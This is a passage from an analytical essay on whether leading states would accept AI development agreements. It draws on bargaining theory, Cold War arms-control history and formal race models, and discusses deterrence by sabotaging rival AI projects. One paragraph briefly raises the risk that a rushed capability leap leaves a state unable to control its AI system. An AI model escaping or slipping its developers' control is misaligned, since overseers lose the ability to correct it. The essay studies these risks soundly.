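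Under this condition, a catastrophe is no worse than getting nothing, which understates how bad human extinction would be. If a catastrophe counted as a loss of 300, the unworried leader would need a share of only about 0.79, and it would accept an agreement that preserved its lead.

Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, similarly argues that the great powers now lack interest in nuclear arms control because their leaders do not think that failing to agree will harm them much. During the Cold War, it took the Cuban Missile Crisis to change leaders' minds. He doubts that lesser scares, such as the Soviet Union's misreading of a NATO exercise in 1983, made governments much more willing to negotiate. He adds that a government that looks eager for a deal encourages its rival to demand more. A leading state may therefore sound less worried about AI than its own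 test results would justify.

### Relative gains

The participation condition covers only the leader's own payoff. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states also care about what their partners receive, because a partner that grows stronger today may be a dangerous enemy later. His formula, with one letter changed, is U = V − g(W − V), where V is a state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and g is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them.

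Suppose a frightened leader is offered a 0.7 share. The agreement is worth 53 to it and racing is worth 48, so it would gain 5 by agreeing. The follower would gain 15, because it would get 27 instead of 12. If both states judge the deal by these gains, the leader's satisfaction changes by 5 − 10g. It therefore refuses if g exceeds one half, even though the agreement would make it better off.

Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this worry blocks cooperation only when there are just two states, and they care a great deal about the gap between them and hardly at all about their own gains. When more states are involved, a state that refuses a bargain to hold back one rival falls behind all the others that are making bargains. This applies less to AI than to trade, because only two states are near the frontier of AI.

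Robert Powell, writing in the same year, thought that states fear unequal gains when a rival could use the gap to threaten them with force, even if they don't mind the gap in itself. If war would do little enough damage to be a real option, the state that gains less may later lose territory. If war would ruin both sides, the gap does little harm and the states can cooperate. Nuclear weapons would make war between the United States and China ruinous, so by Powell's reasoning the follower's larger gain should not trouble the leader much, unless advanced AI offers a way around nuclear deterrence.

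### Commitment problems

A commitment problem can block a deal even between fully informed states. Powell developed Fearon's account of it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

Suppose a leader and a follower dispute benefits worth 100 this year and 100 next year. The leader could force the issue now, with a 0.8 chance of winning both years' benefits, but each side would lose 10 in the process. Forcing the issue is therefore worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to the leader and 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 to the follower. Both would do better under a settlement that gave the leader 80 and the follower 20 each year, for totals of 160 and 40.

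But suppose the settlement also lets the follower catch up, so that next year the leader would have only an even chance of winning a conflict. The follower will then offer it no more than 40, which is 50 minus the cost of fighting. Even if the follower hands over everything this year, the leader can expect only 140 in total, so it refuses, although neither side has hidden anything. If the leader's chance next year fell only to 0.65, it could expect as much as 155, and a settlement would be possible. Powell finds that, in general, bargains fail when the shift in power will be large and fast compared with what a conflict would destroy.

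With AI, the problem affects both states. A leader that pauses may fear that the follower will use the time to catch up and then resume development. A follower may fear that the leader will ignore its promises once it has superintelligence. Disclosure does not remove either fear. A less revealing method of inspection would lower k, but the leader would still have no control over what a stronger follower does in five years.

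### Why the most powerful state may want an agreement

A state that refuses an agreement may still want one on better terms. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Stephen Krasner studied how states share out resources such as radio frequencies. The states mostly agreed that some rules were better than none, but disagreed about which rules, since each set favoured somebody. The more powerful states usually got the rules they preferred. In the table above, two frightened governments would both accept any share for the leader from 0.64 to 0.87. By Krasner's reasoning, the leader will use its power to push towards 0.87, and a leader that turns down 0.7 may be waiting for a better offer.

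Other scholars expect the strongest state to do the most for cooperation. Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. A stabiliser keeps its markets open to other countries' goods, lends when others stop lending, and supplies cash in a panic. The largest economy has reason to do this because it loses most in a collapse. The leader in the AI example also has more to lose, since each percentage point of catastrophe risk that an agreement removes is worth 0.8 to the leader and 0.2 to the follower. That fits the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which the follower is more reluctant to pause.

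Robert Keohane accepted in *After Hegemony* (1984) that a dominant state can help to found international institutions, but argued that these can outlast its dominance because they make negotiation easier and give members information about what the others are doing. He also thought that a government whose decisions outsiders can observe makes a more attractive partner than a secretive one, since others can judge how likely it is to keep its promises. Openness may therefore bring a leading state better terms, which would offset part of k.

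Most of this evidence comes from trade and finance. The trade rules that the United States accepted after 1945 constrained its tariffs but did not require it to limit its economic growth. A limit on the capability of AI systems would require the leading state to give up part of the advantage that makes it the leader. Kindleberger's argument applies more easily to incident warnings and shared safety standards, which reduce danger without changing states' relative positions.

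### The case for keeping an AI lead

Katzke and Futerman quote two people who argued in 2024 for seeking a lead in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that states with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

If superintelligence could disarm every other state, a state that came second could not recover. An agreement would then be dangerous even if cheating were fairly unlikely. In the example, a frightened leader that keeps its 0.8 share values an honest agreement at 62 and a race at 48. Suppose the follower might cheat undetected, win, and leave the leader with nothing. If the leader puts the chance of this above about one in five, it is better off racing, even though it believes a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe.

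A lead may also make development safer, since a state that is a year ahead, unlike one that is barely ahead, can spend some of that time on testing. Supporters of a lead would also rather have the most powerful technology in the world controlled by a country with courts and elections than by a one-party state.

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* accepts the premise about military dominance and argues that racing would then be self-defeating. They reason that for superintelligence to give a decisive advantage, it must both overcome nuclear deterrence and bring a leap in capability too fast for rivals to match. But rivals that understood this would see the leader's project as a threat to their existence. They might attack its data centres or chip factories before it finished, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. In a war game the paper cites, the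 states that were behind regularly went to war with the leader.

The leader could avoid this danger if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would have nobody to race against. It could try to hide the project, but its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably give it away. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. Espionage makes matters worse, because the lead disappears if spies can steal the leader's work, and if they can't, force is the rivals' main remaining option.

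Katzke and Futerman describe two more ways a leading state could lose even if it avoided a war. A leap in AI capability fast enough to defeat every army would leave little time to develop methods of controlling the system, so the state might lose control of it. If the state kept control, the few people in charge would be far more powerful than any court or legislature, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

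Their illustration gives each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. On the only reading that fits their text, a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if a state thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is more than one in nine. This is why they think verification can work even if it is far from perfect. The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. People who favor seeking a lead would set that payoff much higher, and at 12 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

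The two sides therefore share the premise about military dominance but disagree about what happens before a state achieves it. Supporters of a lead expect the leading state to stay far enough ahead that rivals cannot stop it, and to use the margin for safety. Katzke and Futerman expect rivals to notice, and expect the resulting competition to use up the margin. As defensive realists, they also assume that China mainly wants security, and someone who thinks it wants dominance has no reason to expect it to hold back.

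Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, rejects the shared premise that reaching AGI first would bring a sudden military advantage. A strike to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons would have to succeed the first time, without a realistic test, against an enemy that could use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose its plans at random. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop a bomb that agents had smuggled into a city. If he is right, states have less reason to race for AGI or to attack a state that is racing for it. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that governments act on what they believe about a technology, so a false alarm could still start a war.

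The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is strongest against people who expect the most from superintelligence, and much weaker against a government that expects steady commercial and military gains. Katzke and Futerman say that the dominant view in American politics is that the country should keep a general technological advantage over China, and that a state can pursue such an advantage without racing to superintelligence. A government with that view may well see little danger in continuing development, like the unworried leader in the example, and refuse a limit for ordinary commercial and military reasons.

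### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only state with nuclear weapons, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous stages of nuclear work everywhere, from uranium mines to reactors. It would inspect every country, and no state could veto its own punishment for a violation. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge.

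Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban the weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, and then work out controls. He also refused to give up the veto. At the end of the year the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not pass the Security Council over a Soviet veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

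The American terms protected the leading state at every stage. The United States would keep its bombs until other countries had opened their territory to inspection, and its scientists would still know how to build them after giving them up. Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and industry first, then trust the United States to complete the last step. The Soviet proposal reversed the order and would have required the same trust from the United States. More information about bombs, however much, would not have solved this commitment problem.

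Each government also knew things the other did not. The United States kept secret that it had only about nine bombs in the middle of 1946. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had given the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and American codebreakers did not identify him until 1949. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, but it needed only three more after 1946. Washington therefore overestimated how long its monopoly would last, which made waiting seem less risky. Moscow expected to break the monopoly on its own, so it had less reason to make sacrifices to end it.

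These secrets may not have changed the outcome. Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) portrays him as determined to have the weapon whatever the Americans offered. Dean Acheson, whose committee had written an earlier version of the plan, objected to Baruch's position on the veto, and some critics suspect that Baruch wanted the Soviets to refuse. In August 1946 Congress also restricted the sharing of nuclear secrets, even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

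### Multiple-warhead missiles in SALT I

By 1969 the Soviet Union was close to matching the United States in long-range missiles, but the United States led in *multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles* (MIRVs). A missile with MIRVs carries several nuclear warheads and sends each to a different target. The United States had begun flight tests in August 1968, and the Soviet Union did not begin its own until 1973. The two countries opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. The SALT I agreements they signed in May 1972 did not restrict MIRVs.

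*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) uses American archives to reconstruct what officials knew. In 1969 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its large SS-9 missiles. With 400 SS-9s, it would have 3,200 accurate warheads to aim at 1,054 American land-based missiles. The agency's director, Gerard Smith, who also led the American delegation, proposed that both sides "stop where we are" by banning missile defences and MIRVs, which are multiple warheads on one missile that can each be aimed at a different target. Even some of the staff of Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, came to support the idea, but President Nixon forbade Smith to present it.

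Smith was in a hurry because a ban would soon be much harder to verify. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, but once a state had a tested design, other states could not tell whether a missile in its silo carried one warhead or several. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven tests and planned 21 more over the next year. It finished testing in the summer of 1970. After that, a ban on flight tests would have made the American advantage permanent, because American engineers knew their design worked and Soviet engineers could never have found out whether theirs did.

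In April 1970 the two governments finally exchanged proposals on MIRVs.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Ban | Allow |
| Production | Allow | Ban |
| Deployment | Ban | Ban |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

Each proposal protected the side that made it. Under the American terms, the United States could have kept building a weapon that the Soviet Union was not allowed to test. The Soviet terms would have halted American production, giving Soviet engineers a chance to catch up.

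Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger demanded on-site inspection so that they could show Congress an offer Moscow was sure to reject. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, remembered it the same way. In a passage quoted by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009), he recalls Kissinger joking that the Soviets were smart to suggest banning something only the Americans had. A declassified paper in the National Security Archive supports part of this account. An official advisory committee pointed out that the United States had never proposed a flight-test ban without on-site inspection, although the committee's studies indicated that the United States could adequately monitor such a ban. According to *Nixon and Arms Control*, some officials and outside experts were still arguing for a complete ban on testing and deployment at the end of 1970, after Nixon and Kissinger had rejected one.

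American officials, by contrast, blamed Moscow for the failure. *Special SALT Brief Notes* (1972), a set of points for defending the agreements, says Moscow wanted to limit production and deployment but would not admit the inspectors that such limits required. That criticism is fair, but it does not explain why Washington never offered to ban tests alone. Potter (1977) calls it a myth of SALT that an effective and verifiable ban was feasible before 1970 but not later.

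Some officials also argued that a ban would come too late. The Soviet Union had tested an SS-9 missile with three warheads that it could not aim separately. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* recounts that the Pentagon official John Foster told Congress in 1969 that Moscow might deploy this system after ground tests alone. In 1972 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, declined to discuss whether the warheads could be aimed independently. The ambiguity of the tests helped those who wanted to go ahead.

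SALT I limited launchers but not warheads. It allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054. Kissinger's deputy calculated that, with submarine missiles included, the United States would still have about 5,900 warheads to the Soviet Union's 3,700. Kissinger told the Senate he was confident of keeping this lead even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. The Soviets began deploying them in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to their land-based missiles.

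By then the American position had reversed. In March 1973 Kissinger privately warned of "an unbelievable strategic problem" if Soviet MIRVs remained unlimited. Two months later, before Soviet tests had begun, he asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to agree not to test MIRVs on land-based missiles. The proposal would have let the United States keep the MIRVs it already had, and Brezhnev flatly refused. In 1974 the two countries settled on a ceiling of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs for each side, but they did not turn it into a treaty before President Ford left office.

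Kissinger later said he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world". Arms Control Wonk (2016) responds that Kissinger and every other key participant knew what would happen, and the Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger the Revisionist* points out that the Senate had warned him. Kieninger thinks Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would catch up. These explanations are compatible, since a government can know that its rival will follow and still expect to stay ahead. In terms of the participation condition, Nixon and Kissinger overestimated what they would gain by competing, even though their own files contained the evidence against that estimate.

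The military damage was smaller than many Americans feared. The official Pentagon history, OSD Historical Office's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, describes the fear that a couple of hundred large Soviet missiles with accurate MIRVs could destroy the American land-based force in a surprise attack. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, agrees that MIRVs allowed the Soviet Union to overtake the United States in land-based forces. But according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *In defense of silo based ICBMs* (2021), Soviet missiles could have destroyed no more than about 20% of the silos of the Minuteman, the main American missile, at any time in the 1970s. The Soviet Union could hope to destroy more than half only in the 1980s.

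Nixon and Kissinger also had motives that had little to do with the lead. MIRVs were a cheap way to add firepower, and they could overwhelm Soviet missile defences. Nixon wanted to make progress in SALT depend on Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of the negotiator Paul Nitze, argues that the two men wanted an agreement to improve relations with Moscow and did not care about its details. No one knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a full ban, since Smith was never allowed to propose one.

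The same negotiations produced a strict limit on missile defences, another technology in which American officials thought they were ahead. *The Purposes of Arms Control* attributes this to opposition in Congress. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over funding a missile defence system, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, had wanted a dozen sites but now doubted that Congress would pay for them, so they supported an agreement that would hold the Soviet Union to the same low level. When the Senate later seemed willing to fund four sites, the two men demanded four for the United States and one for the Soviet Union.

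Their demands rose and fell with what the United States could expect to build without an agreement, as the participation condition predicts. Because Congress would not fund the use of the American technical lead, the United States gave up little by limiting it. The treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two sites. It also permitted research and let either side withdraw, so a later American government could still use the lead.

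## How uncertainty about who is ahead affects racing and bargaining

Under the participation condition, a government compares an agreement with a race, so it needs some idea of who would win. American officials in 1969 could at least watch Soviet missile tests. Officials judging a foreign AI programme today have much less evidence, and they may not know much more about companies in their own country.

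### What governments cannot see

Developers test new models before releasing them, and they never release some at all. A foreign government that judges the race by released products therefore sees an earlier stage of it. Hardware is easier to follow because, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a fairly small number of large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power.

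But counting chips leaves out algorithms. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low estimate, a state with a third of its rival's computing power could match that rival by being a year ahead in algorithms. At the high estimate, it would need a lead of only about three months.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure. Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) quotes a report that senior policymakers from the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading American developers professed surprise. Officials may find it convenient to claim that nobody warned them. The developers' surprise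 is better evidence, since they had strong commercial reasons to watch DeepSeek.

A company can also know more than its own government. Anthropic knew what Claude Mythos Preview could do before the public heard of it in April 2026. The executive order asking companies to give the American government early access to such models suggests that officials cannot already see inside the companies. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps points out that companies' timetables and incentives can differ from their governments', which weakens the signals governments send one another. An American president could sincerely promise restraint while being wrong about what American companies were doing.

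The Chinese government may be better placed to get information from Chinese AI firms. Arnold writes that the leading ones have close ties to the state and must assist it on request. But officials still have to know what to ask for.

### A model in which openness raises the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models an AI race and concludes that rivals are not necessarily safer when they know each other's strength.

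In the model, teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is *enmity*. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger µ means that winning depends more on skill and less on skimping on safety.

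In the first case, two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2 know neither their own capability nor each other's. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the half of races that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(2e), which is 1 here, so both teams take every precaution and there is no disaster.

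Suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. Each sets its safety at its capability divided by 1 + e, up to a maximum of 1. A strong team can be careful because it expects to win anyway, while a weak team takes more risk to improve its chance of winning. The average risk of disaster is one in three.

If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.5. With e = 1, the follower gets nothing if the leader succeeds, so it prefers almost a 50% chance of succeeding itself. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety level to 0.3. In general, the leader can keep the follower from overtaking it only if its safety level is no higher than its lead divided by e. The average risk in this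 case is five in twelve, or about 42%.

| Capabilities of leader and follower | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 0.6 | 10% | 0% |
| 1.8 and 1.6 | 10% | 80% |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 60% | 30% |

Openness reduces the danger if the teams discover that they are far apart, but greatly increases it if two strong teams discover that they are close. When progress is private, a reckless team can win only if both teams are weak, since a strong team would otherwise have won. When progress is public, a reckless team can win whenever the two teams are close, which happens more often.

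Even in this model, openness sometimes reduces risk. When enmity (e) and the importance of skill (µ) are both 0.5, the average risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each also knows the other's. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest more sharing when enmity is low and skill matters little, and more secrecy otherwise. Risk is never higher when teams know no one's capability, including their own, than in either of the other two cases, but a government cannot make its scientists unaware of their own capability.

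### When a small lead does not settle the race

In the Armstrong model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relax this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which is in the 2024 volume of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*.

Two states again receive capabilities between 0 and µ and choose safety levels s₁ and s₂. Each state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety. The chance that State 1 wins is

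exp(m × k₁) ÷ [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)],

where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 88% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong's. With e again standing for enmity, State 1's expected payoff is

s₁ × Pr(1 wins) + (1 − e) × s₂ × Pr(2 wins).

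It gains from its own safe success and, unless enmity is complete, also gains something from its rival's.

The case of full public knowledge shows how decisiveness works. The risks below follow from the payoff formula with e = 1.

| Decisiveness m | Risk if the states are equal | Risk if the leader's capability is higher by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% |
| 5 | 60% | 17% |
| 10 | 80% | 18% |

Two equal states each choose a safety level of 2/m, or full safety if m is below 2. When m is 2, reducing safety raises a state's chance of winning so little that equal rivals both choose full safety. When m is higher, a small reduction in safety raises the chance of winning a lot, so both states make it. A state that is far ahead stays careful at all these values of m. The 8% in the top row comes entirely from the follower, which loses nothing by taking risks because it regards its rival's success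 as no better than a disaster.

With µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. As m falls, close rivals that can see each other's capabilities restore their precautions quickly, because they know that cutting corners no longer brings much advantage. States that know only their own capability do so more slowly. Total ignorance is again never more dangerous than private knowledge.

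How much openness increases the risk in a very decisive race also depends on the other values. At the extreme where the better performer always wins, Armstrong's formulas give a risk of about 49% under both private and public knowledge if µ is 1.44 and e is 0.9. If µ is 3, the risk is 13% under private knowledge and 27% under public knowledge. Basing a disclosure policy on these models would require estimating three numbers that nobody has measured for AI.

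Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each bears only part of the consequences of its carelessness. If one state minds a disaster less, as they expect of autocracies, its carelessness makes its rival less careful too.

In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had about 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But the United States learned in 1961 that it was ahead and still went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so the belief that it was behind cannot explain the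 whole build-up.

The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 fits the model's prediction about close rivals. It showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite programme that he had been content to run slowly. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. These cases show whether governments sped up, so they are weaker evidence about safety.

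The atomic bomb project bears more directly on safety. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, American officials could forecast the remaining work fairly well. Spending rose steeply, and the first test went ahead in 1945 even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations had shown that this was unlikely, but some scientists worried until the test was over.

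Some comparable evidence exists for AI, though it concerns companies. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, reports that outside testers now get a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a finished model for many months. He accepts that better testing procedures explain part of the change. Companies that compete closely and can see each other's products are roughly in the position that is dangerous in the theoretical models.

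Kreps defends openness on different grounds. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She also thinks faster development would be safer if governments could observe it through published evaluations and the scale of computing. Emery-Xu's model supports her if the observations show a wide gap or if small leads matter little. But if the United States and China found that they were level shortly before a decisive breakthrough, that knowledge could make both less careful.

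### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Ignorance of who is ahead can also make an agreement easier to reach. Suppose two states compete for a prize worth 100, and racing costs each 15. At even odds, racing is worth 35 to each (half of 100, minus 15), so both would gain by splitting the prize equally instead.

Now suppose both learn that A would win with probability 0.9. Racing is worth 75 to A, so A demands at least 75. Racing is worth −5 to B, so B would rather accept a small share than race. They can still agree, but no longer on equal terms.

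| A's chance of winning | Least A will accept | Most B will concede |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 35 | 65 |
| 0.65 | 50 | 80 |
| 0.73 | 58 | 88 |
| 0.90 | 75 | 100 |

State A will not accept an equal split once its chance of winning exceeds 65%. At the 73% chance that Roussel and colleagues assume for a leader in AI, A wants at least 58 out of 100. An agreement that treats both states alike may therefore look fair to diplomats but leave the leader worse off than a race would.

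In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that public information can leave everyone worse off if it arrives before people can share their risks. This is known as the *Hirshleifer effect*. For example, homeowners can insure one another against fire only while none of them knows whose house will burn.

In the example, suppose that the news is equally likely to favour A or B, and that the favoured state then gets 87.5, the midpoint between 75 and 100, while the other gets 12.5. Each state still expects 50 on average, so a state that does not mind risk loses nothing by waiting for the news. But if a state's satisfaction rises with the square root of its share, it values this gamble the same as a guaranteed 41.5. It would therefore give up as much as 8.5 of its expected 50 to sign before the news arrives.

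Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan described a similar advantage of uncertainty when people choose rules. Behind their *veil of uncertainty*, people cannot predict how a rule will affect them over time, so they have reason to prefer one they could tolerate in whatever position they end up. The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to international agreements. The parties still know who they are, unlike the people behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, who choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society.

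Both ideas require that the states be equally ignorant. If A secretly knows that it will win, it will refuse an equal split, and B can learn from the refusal. Even if the states sign early, one that later discovers it has a 0.9 chance of winning could get 75 by leaving an agreement that gives it 50, so it has reason to leave unless the penalty for leaving is more than 25.

The United States and China can both see roughly who leads in AI today, so it is too late for them to negotiate without knowing who is ahead. But their uncertainty about other things may still help them agree. Neither knows which country will have the first serious AI accident, for example, so equal duties to give warning could suit both. They also know less about who will lead in ten years than about who will lead next year, which makes equal terms easier to defend in a long-term agreement.

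### Why a follower hides its weakness or its progress

Khrushchev's boast concealed weakness. A follower may get better terms by seeming stronger than it is, as a leader can. In the example, if A's true chance of winning is 0.9 but B persuades A that it is only 0.6, A will accept as little as 45 instead of 75. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Andrew Kydd in which states arm in secret when others consider them weak, to improve their bargaining position. In another model, by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori, states keep their capabilities secret for the same purpose, even though this makes war more likely.

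Bluffing may backfire, because a leader that believes its rival is close behind may race harder. A follower that is making progress therefore has reason to look weaker than it is. Proof that it was catching up could lead to tighter export controls, better security at the leader's companies or even an attack. Arnold suggests that China might spread false information understating its progress, both to avoid sabotage and to win the race.

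A follower can switch from exaggerating its capabilities to hiding them as it catches up. While it is far behind, exaggeration may win it concessions and seldom provokes violence. Once it is close enough to frighten the leader, hiding its capabilities is safer. The leader should therefore doubt a distant follower's claims and avoid treating a close follower's silence as a sign of weakness, but it needs to know the size of the gap to tell which kind of follower it faces.

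Companies do not always want the secrecy that would suit their governments. Leading Chinese firms increasingly release open models, which anyone can download and examine. These releases give foreign intelligence services useful evidence, but only about the models the firms choose to release.

### Preventive attack on incomplete evidence

A commitment problem can lead a state to attack a rising rival even when it has accurate information about the rival. Poor information adds the danger of attacking by mistake. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that if a state could observe its rival's military investments perfectly, the threat of attack would deter any investment large enough to justify an attack. A rival that can invest in secret may hope to finish a new weapon before the state can stop it. A state that suspects this may attack without proof, and so may attack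 a rival that has built nothing. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction.

A leading state can rationally attack a rival that is not close to a decisive advance. Suppose the leader sees a 30% chance that the rival is secretly close to one, and would lose 60 units if the rival achieved it. Attacking would certainly stop the advance, but the leader would lose 15 units. Waiting carries an expected loss of 18, so the leader attacks, despite a 70% chance that there is nothing to stop. It would attack whenever it put the chance of an advance above 25%. If it would lose only 6 units by attacking, that threshold would fall to 10%. Debs and Monteiro likewise conclude that more effective preventive attacks are more likely to hit innocent states.

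In 2016, Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe published a model of nuclear proliferation in which a strong state receives imperfect signals about a rival's progress towards a weapon. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise it, the strong state's estimate of how soon the rival will have a weapon predicts preventive war better than the existence of a programme does. A follower could therefore work openly for years and face a threat only once the leader believed little time remained, whether or not that belief was correct.

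Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive vary widely. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted that same year that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. A government that accepted Brundage's forecast would believe it had far less time to wait for better evidence about a rival.

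A state that fears losing the race will not necessarily attack. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, suggests that China might let American companies lead and then exploit their discoveries as a fast follower. A state with that strategy would harm itself by destroying the programme it hoped to copy. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which presents a related model of risky technology races, finds that a follower that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

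### Can rivals see enough for threats of sabotage to work?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the fear of preventive attack as a source of stability. Under *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. This threat should deter its leaders from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in this situation. Deterrence requires, among other things, that rivals notice a bid in time and do not mistake ordinary work for one.

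Arnold doubts that they can. Chips and data centres are visible but may be poor guides to progress, as R1 showed. A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can confirm it, and the agencies have to watch many laboratories at once. A spy who can judge how close a state is to superintelligence can probably also steal the means of getting there, so that state has reason to keep out even a spy whose reports would reassure its rival.

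Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They add that the necessary data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that security at most laboratories is lax. They also say that, under most projections, rivals would have months or years to respond after the start of an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. Transparency and verification could improve visibility further, though inspections may themselves expose secrets.

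The reply is convincing about large projects but less so about what happens inside them. A satellite can find a data centre, but from above, one that runs automated research looks much like one that serves millions of customers. Hendrycks and Khoja name an intelligence recursion as an activity that would clearly justify disruption. For the threat of disruption to work well, a rival has to detect how the computers are being used.

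The difficulty is greater because dangerous projects are presumably rare. Suppose one large data centre in 20 hosts a forbidden project, and an intelligence agency detects 90% of those projects but also raises false alarms about 10% of the innocent centres. Among 200 centres, it would raise nine correct alarms and 19 false ones, so about two in three would be false. A government that acted on every alarm would mostly sabotage harmless work, and a state that expects sabotage whether or not it runs a forbidden project gains little by refraining from one.

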